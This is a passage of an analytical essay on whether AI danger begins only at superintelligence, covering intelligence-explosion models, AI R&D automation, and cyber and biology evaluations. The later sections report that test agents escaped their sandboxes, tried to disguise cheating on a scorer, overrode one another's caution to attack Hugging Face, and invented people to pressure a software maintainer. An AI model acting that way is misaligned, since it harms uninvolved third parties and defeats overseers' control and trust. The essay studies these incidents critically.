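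Defenders can fix software much faster than they can protect living things. Nobody could make Guam's birds resistant to snakes, and even a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. A manufacturer can send a security update to millions of devices in days, but the update helps only if people install it. A commenter on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that fixes for the flaw behind the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had been available for months before either attack. Many cheap devices never receive updates at all. An AI worm that could find a different weakness in each machine would also be harder to stop with a single fix.

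Geography slows an invasive species more than it slows software. The brown tree snake took about two decades to cross Guam, and the ocean has so far helped keep it from becoming established in Hawaii. A program can cross an ocean in seconds, so the nearest equivalent to an island is a network with no connection to the internet. Inspection before departure should still work for software much as it does for snakes. A developer that stops its models' weights from leaving its own systems reduces the number of introductions, but this doesn't affect models that anyone can already download.

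Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Zhou and Freeman's advice to make systems harder to enter and to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". The advice makes sense even if *R* is uncertain, because making systems harder to enter lowers *R* for criminals' worms as well as for rogue AI.

People can also redesign software on purpose, whereas a virus or a snake can't redesign itself. If a worm fails because its *R* is 0.9, its author can study what went wrong and release a better version the next day. Defenders can also use AI to study the worm, so the redesign may not favour the attacker. A sufficiently capable worm might not need its author, because it could rewrite its own software or train a better model if it found enough computing power. How fast it spread would then depend partly on how good AI systems were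 at improving AI.

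## Whether AI progress has a point of runaway growth

Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion combined two events, either of which could happen without the other: AI overtaking people, and AI starting to speed up its own progress. AI that was excellent at AI research but poor at most other things might speed up its own development long before it overtook people in general. AI might also overtake people at everything but then improve slowly, because each gain was harder to find than the last.

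### When AI overtakes people

AI systems can be good at one part of a job and bad at another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects results on how well AI does AI research. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Leading models also generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can complete, though they may need hours or days.

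This makes it hard to say when AI overtakes people. Suppose AI passes the best people at mathematics in 2026, at programming in 2028, at running a company in 2032 and at nursing in 2045. Any of these dates could count, depending on whether AI must lead in one skill, most of them or all of them. The date also depends on whether we compare AI with average people or specialists, and on how much time the people get for each task.

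Even if AI's skills improve unevenly, it may still come to exceed people at everything, with its weakest skills reaching human level last. By then its strongest skills would probably be far beyond ours, so a superintelligence might arrive when developers fixed one remaining weakness. People would already have lived for years with systems that were superhuman at most things, and on the capability view the danger would have begun during those years.

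The last weakness could still matter a great deal, because a small gain in skill can bring a large gain in speed. Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a person one day. If AI does nine of them almost instantly, the project takes one day instead of ten. If AI then learns the tenth, people no longer hold the project up.

Speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time, a rule engineers call Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues report that by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's bottleneck is now the people who review the code.

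An earlier dispute about sudden progress concerned "emergent abilities", a term Jason Wei and colleagues used in 2022 for abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. On some tests, scores stayed close to chance as models grew and then shot up. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, a test might require a ten-digit answer and give a mark only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, its chance of getting the mark rises from 0.1% to 35% to 90%.

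That dispute was about differences between small and large models, so we can learn little from it about whether AI progress speeds itself up. But steady gains can have sudden effects even if the jump comes only from the scoring. If the ten digits were the code to a lock, the model would go from almost never opening it to usually opening it.

### Growth that feeds itself

An AI system can improve something without helping to build a better AI. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that correct their work during one task, systems that keep what they learned for later tasks, and systems that change how future updates are produced, judged or accepted. The paper uses the term "recursive development" only for the last kind.

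A simple equation shows when such a process runs away. Let *I* be the level of AI capability and *t* the time in years. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*ᵏ

The left side is the rate at which capability grows. On the right, *c* sets the overall speed and *k* is the strength of the feedback. If capability rises by 1%, its growth rate rises by about *k*%. The table starts from *I* = 1 and sets *c* at 1 a year.

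| Time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

AI helps to improve AI in all three columns, but growth runs away only in the last. By the time capability reaches 4, its percentage growth rate has halved at *k* = 0.5, stayed the same at *k* = 1 and doubled at *k* = 1.5.

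The threshold, *k* = 1, is a level of feedback rather than intelligence, so nothing special happens in the equation when *I* reaches the human level. In practice, though, reaching human level at AI research might change *k*. While people do most of the research, a better AI speeds up only part of it. Once AI does all of the research, each improvement speeds up all of it. Good may therefore have been right to connect the two events, but the connection depends on skill at AI research rather than general intelligence.

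Passing the threshold does not by itself make progress fast. With *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 10, capability grows 36-fold in the first year without running away. With *k* = 1.1 and *c* = 0.1, it runs away, but only after a century. Estimating how long people would have to respond therefore requires both *k* and *c*.

### Why the curve would bend

Nothing real becomes infinite, so *k* can't stay above 1 forever. One limit is the time each cycle of improvement takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the cycles keep getting shorter. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build the next, which is ten times as capable. Capability rises 10,000-fold in a year but is finite at every date. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, starting from three months, infinitely many cycles fit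 into six months, and capability becomes infinite even if each cycle adds only a fixed amount.

Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way. The 2026 paper *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines the delay as the time before an improvement in AI speeds up research, and treats it separately from the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress.

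Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less, which could happen even if growth later stopped. The second meaning matters more for safety, because even a temporary burst could leave people too little time to correct mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, since AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If two processes each use half of the computation and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the total falls only by about half. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

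### What the trends can show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. But how much capability a point represents is a matter of assumption. A steady rise in the index means steady growth if each point adds the same amount of capability, but exponential growth if each point multiplies capability by the same factor, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. So we can't tell from the shape of the index's trend whether *k* has passed 1.

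METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more natural unit. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. In 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that took people seconds.

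That is a huge rise, but the test cannot measure progress past its ceiling. A true figure of 20 hours or 200 could still be reported as "at least 16". Other tests have the same problem. Anthropic describes one in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems now reach the ceilings of tests within months, even when those tests were meant to stay difficult for years.

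Acceleration might also come from spending. The computing power used to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and the leading companies have recently doubled or tripled their staff each year. Better methods have meanwhile reduced the computing power needed to match an early model, GPT-2, on one measure by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues say that an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. Those inputs grew throughout this period, so the trends can't show whether any acceleration is self-sustaining.

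The feedback can also run through money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms. It could still produce an acceleration that algorithms alone would not.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has started to measure AI's part in the company's research with its R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached this level for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a close collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it hadn't reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

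Anthropic based the index on internal records such as messages between staff. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Even a perfect index of this kind would measure AI's share of the work, not the pace of progress. If AI did 26% of a job instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the job would get done only about 35% faster. The true effect might be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, because people spend time supervising it. The index is consistent with both views described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to earlier programming tools, which made researchers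 faster without replacing them.

### An estimate of today's feedback

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback itself. They break it into three links:

1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
2. how much research effort effectively grows when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They express each of the three links as a ratio of percentage changes and multiply the ratios together. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

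For the first link, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a value of 1. For the third, they use the relation between computing power and Epoch's index, which gives about 6.5. The second link must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

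The real figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% a point. A rise of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs computing power and experiments, so it speeds up by less than the researchers' productivity rises.

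Their conclusion that AI is still below the threshold is plausible but fragile. They take the threefold yearly gain in algorithms from a 2024 estimate that covers only one stage of training. Another estimate they list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers every stage and gives tenfold. With that change alone, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But if AI made Anthropic's staff only twice as productive, the 9% estimate drops to about 4%, below both thresholds. Research effort may also have grown by more than threefold recently, because companies now use far more AI in research. That would weaken the first link and raise the threshold again.

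The 9% is also an average over a period when the feedback was probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The latest models could therefore be much closer to the threshold than the average suggests. Chan and colleagues, who cite the same calculation, judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is likely approaching it.

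### If AI did all the research

Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to the point where AI does all AI research. The 22 authors include Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Better software would then let the same computers do the work of even more researchers.

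They concentrate on software because a better model can be used immediately to develop the next one, while new chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Whether this process accelerates depends on a number they call *r*, the returns to research effort, which measures the growth of the AI workforce against the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays at the same pace if *r* equals 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. The threshold for *k* is also 1, but the two numbers are not interchangeable.

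Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate the feedback while people still do much of the work. But the first link in their calculation is essentially the same quantity as *r*, and they set it at exactly 1. Whether progress stays steady or accelerates dramatically therefore depends on whether *r* is 1 or 1.2, and nobody can measure *r* well.

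Other industries give reasons for caution about predicting runaway growth. In farming and computer chips, companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace of improvement. But their products mostly didn't do the research. Although better chips help engineers design chips, people still had to do much of the work. If AI research were fully automated, Chan and colleagues expect that today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

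### Computing power, data and people

An AI workforce would still need computers for its experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause runaway growth if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This limit is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether they can.

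Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if today's AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, to suggest how much adding researchers could speed up progress. Progress would probably slow dramatically, but that doesn't show that ten times as many researchers would speed it up by the same amount. A laboratory with ten scientists and 100 machines would suffer if it lost nine scientists, but it might gain little from 90 more if the machines were already busy.

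Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by either that computing power or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With computing power fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Any further gain in efficiency does nothing until developers get more computing power. Past improvements did help large models more than small ones, which is consistent with this kind of dependence. But researchers may have chosen those improvements because they expected to have more computing power each year, and they might find different ones if computing power stopped growing.

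A lack of data could hold back some skills but not others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer quickly, so models can learn from their own attempts. In biology, learning may depend on slow and costly experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one in broad skills. A narrow acceleration might bring better algorithms and solutions to old mathematical problems, but much slower progress in messier work. Progress could still spread to other skills if, for example, AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

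People can also intervene. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. Such pauses slow the feedback only while companies keep to them and their competitors don't carry on.

Anthropic thinks AI progress is unlikely to stall, partly because it sees no sign of the curve flattening, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The lack of flattening is weak evidence against a distant ceiling, because on a standard S-shaped curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its initial percentage rate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D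 and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

### Results that would favour each side

The clearest evidence for runaway growth would be algorithms that improved faster and faster while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same. Companies are unlikely to hold both constant on purpose. A more practical sign would be several new models in a row that each raised research productivity by more than the threshold, especially if outsiders could check the figures. It would also help to know whether experiments on small models reliably predict what works on large ones.

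The sceptics' case would be stronger if AI led 80% or 90% of the research at several companies and algorithms still improved at much the same pace. That would suggest that computing power, data or the remaining human work was limiting progress. Better estimates that put *r* below 1 would be evidence against a software-driven explosion, even after full automation.

Runaway growth would support the view that the decisive danger begins at superintelligence, because little time would pass between the first dangerous systems and a superintelligent one. It would support the claim that risk rises sharply, but not the claim that lesser systems pose no grave danger. If AI improved rapidly in programming and mathematics and then stalled, that would favour the capability view, because people might live for years with systems that were superhuman at breaking into computers but ordinary at much else.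 The arguments about adaptation and social reach do not require runaway growth, since software can evolve, and people can come to depend on it, at an ordinary pace.

Proof of runaway growth might also come late. In the equation with *c* = 1, capability after one year is 2.72 if *k* = 1 and 2.87 if *k* = 1.1. No current test could reliably detect that difference. After five years, capability is 148 if *k* = 1 and 1,024 if *k* = 1.1, and in the second case it becomes infinite in the tenth year.

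## What AI systems have done without being superintelligent

No AI system yet meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so everything AI has done so far is evidence about systems below that threshold. A catastrophe caused by one of them would refute the claim that grave danger requires superintelligence. None has happened, but that doesn't prove the claim, because a danger can exist for years before it causes a catastrophe. The record is better evidence on narrower questions that the larger arguments depend on, such as whether AI can give novices dangerous skills, whether it can break into protected networks, and whether people would notice in time if it exceeded its instructions.

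### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to make a pathogen. That depends partly on whether software can replace practical training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial to test this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

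The participants received goals and a list of materials, but no instructions. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

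We can't conclude much from a difference of one person. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. About 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely. Even the top of that range is far below the hundredfold increase that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, although theirs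 was an increase in the number of people who could make a pathogen, not in success at a single task.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not have known enough to spot these mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

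We can't infer from the trial what later models would do. GPT-5 became available to the participants only in the last weeks, and developers have released much more capable systems since. People have also had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

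The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who could catch a model's mistakes and are the people Sotos worries about most. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. The company noted that such research could also lead to better vaccines. The request shows that some people ask AI for dangerous help, but not that the help would have worked or that the person meant harm.

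### Attacks on simulated networks

AI's hacking skills are easier to test because the whole task takes place on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has some access must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

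| Model | Attempts that took over the whole network |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, on a network with industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the result for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI tested jointly with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well behind the 28.5 of the best American models, but anyone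 can now download a model that sometimes completes the whole attack.

"The Last Ones" was easier than many real targets. Nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI therefore built "Zero Energy", a network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the network took five months to design and build, and that AI solved it the first time AISI used it.

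Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to crack the range. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models had a goal but no suggested method. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

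The harder test had limits too. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he notes that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

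Avoiding detection may be harder for AI than breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, found that the model scored 52% on tests of evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it did better at finding and exploiting flaws. It failed against fully hardened targets. A good security team might therefore catch an attack that AISI's automated defences missed. AISI considers its result a minimum, because a larger budget, better software or a human guide could help the models.

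These results are good evidence for the capability view, at least for computer intrusion. Models that still fail some debugging tasks can break into a fairly secure network for less than an expert would charge for a few hours' work. A criminal group could afford many attempts, so a shortage of skilled hackers would no longer be the main constraint. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But "AI-assisted" can mean anything from drafting a deceptive email to running the whole attack, and even a successful intrusion falls far short of causing millions of deaths.

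### Attacks that nobody ordered

People told the models in those simulations to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without being told to. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found flaws in software that the sandboxes shared, used it as a message board and reached the internet through it.

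OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

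The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had found a way to cheat on any task, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents ran programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so neither the attack nor the attempts to disguise the cheating improved the agents' scores.

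The message board made the group more capable than an agent working alone. Agents divided the work and built on one another's discoveries, somewhat as people do in Boyd and colleagues' account of shared knowledge. They could also override one another's caution. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised programs on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another posted approval and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics. OpenAI admits that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

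CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that the outside investigators had limited access to OpenAI's records for six days. They did not examine the company's safeguards or a second attack, in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of what the public knows about why the safeguards failed therefore comes from OpenAI.

AISI had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, because a human attacker would have it. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise, and together these agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

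In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no evidence that it caused harm. But it says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

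We can't infer from these figures how often AI would do this elsewhere. Much of the activity came from one agent, and a mistake in some instructions led agents to believe they couldn't finish without going beyond the task. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI doesn't know when the agents realised they were affecting real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional.

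Tighter internet controls and live monitoring allowed AISI to resume most of its evaluations by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In September, AISI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Bad security or bad behaviour?

Some experts blame people more than AI for what happened at OpenAI. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack an example of negligence.

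OpenAI had not given the agents it was testing the protections it uses for its customers, which it later found can reduce the tendency to attack computer systems more than 100-fold. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

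Lax security explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Misra attributes the attempts to their training. If he is right, the training rewarded behaviour that OpenAI didn't want, which is a form of misalignment. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its computer systems and send unauthorised messages became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Better security would have contained this behaviour without removing its cause. Even if such attempts became 100 times rarer, many could still occur across millions of runs.

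An essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, argues that people can take these capabilities seriously without attributing a will to the machines. According to the essay, training had taught the agents to cheat by rewarding cheating that nobody caught, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured sandbox. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

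A system can do harm without a will of its own, as the rabies virus does, but whether it has one affects the remedy. If agents break rules because their training rewards them for never giving up, developers may be able to fix this by rewarding them for stopping when a task is impossible, which OpenAI says it is now trying to do. But an agent with a lasting goal of its own might learn to stop during tests and still pursue the goal elsewhere.

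Breakthrough Journal also points out that the well-known incidents all happened while developers or evaluators were testing models, not in ordinary commercial use. This does limit what we can conclude about ordinary use, but the tests themselves are still concerning because the agents targeted people and companies that had not agreed to take part.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the attack is "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely." The attack clearly shows that OpenAI failed to contain its agents. The problem isn't confined to one careless company, because AISI, whose job is to study dangerous models, also misjudged what its agents would do. But both organisations left out precautions they already knew about, so the incidents don't show whether developers could have controlled these models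 by using all the precautions they had.

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND says that groups of agents already exceed people's ability to monitor them. OpenAI disagrees in the case of the agents' attack on Hugging Face, saying its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that claim in late August, after studying what the agents had done. A better test would be whether the monitoring catches a kind of misbehaviour its designers haven't seen before.

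### The reply that people recovered

Someone who puts the decisive threshold at superintelligence could accept all of this evidence. Hugging Face is still operating, and the agents that attacked it are no longer running uncontrolled. AISI stopped its tests within an hour. The simulated attacks harmed nobody, the software that copied itself did so mostly in laboratories, and AI's effects on people's political opinions largely faded. Yudkowsky and Soares expect weaker systems to fail in ways that people survive.

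Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who did not work on its report, told CBS News that the Hugging Face attack was a warning of failures that could "put humanity out of commission" if the models were more capable. On his reading, the attack shows how people might lose control, but not that today's systems could take control permanently.

The reply is right about these incidents. Their worst confirmed result is a break-in and the loss of some data, which is nowhere near a catastrophe, let alone an existential one. But the record doesn't support the claim that only superintelligence is dangerous, because people can look back at a record only if humanity has survived every failure in it.

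OpenAI realized that its agents were behind the attack only on 20 July, too late to stop it. That was about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face and almost two months after one of the company's teams had seen the first signs. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were looking for information about a test. If a person had directed the same skills at a hospital or a water supply, the company might have discovered the attack just as late, with much worse results. Whether people can recover from an attack therefore depends on the attacker's aims as well as its intelligence.

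The first premise of the threshold argument is that people can notice and correct systems below some level of capability. That is still true of these systems, but people corrected them later than they should have. The delay is a problem for the premise, and it also makes waiting for a clear threshold look unwise, wherever existential danger begins.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It delayed its largest planned training run and strengthened its monitoring, so the warning had some effect. Yet less than two months after the attack became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing more capable models. This only partly supports people who doubt that warnings will produce an adequate response, because a company can act on a warning without stopping altogether.

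### Where companies and laws draw lines

Most of the thresholds developers have set concern particular capabilities rather than general intelligence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separately considers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated "High" if it could strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

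A model can reach the threshold for one kind of harm but not another. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but not in cybersecurity. A single scale of intelligence could not describe that result. By September 2026, OpenAI (2026) had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

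Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help expert teams to create new ones that could do far more damage than past disasters. The trial by Hong and colleagues is relevant to CB-1 because its participants were novices, but it provides almost no evidence about CB-2.

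Laws tend to use quantities that officials can check more easily. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. That threshold is 100,000 times lower than the amount Karnofsky assumed for the first human-level AI, so the law covers models well short of superintelligence. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk.

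Some American states also consider a company's size. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies its strictest duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A revenue test spares small companies the cost of complying, and large companies often have more users. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A small company could train a dangerous model with borrowed money and let anyone download it.

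### What such lines could miss

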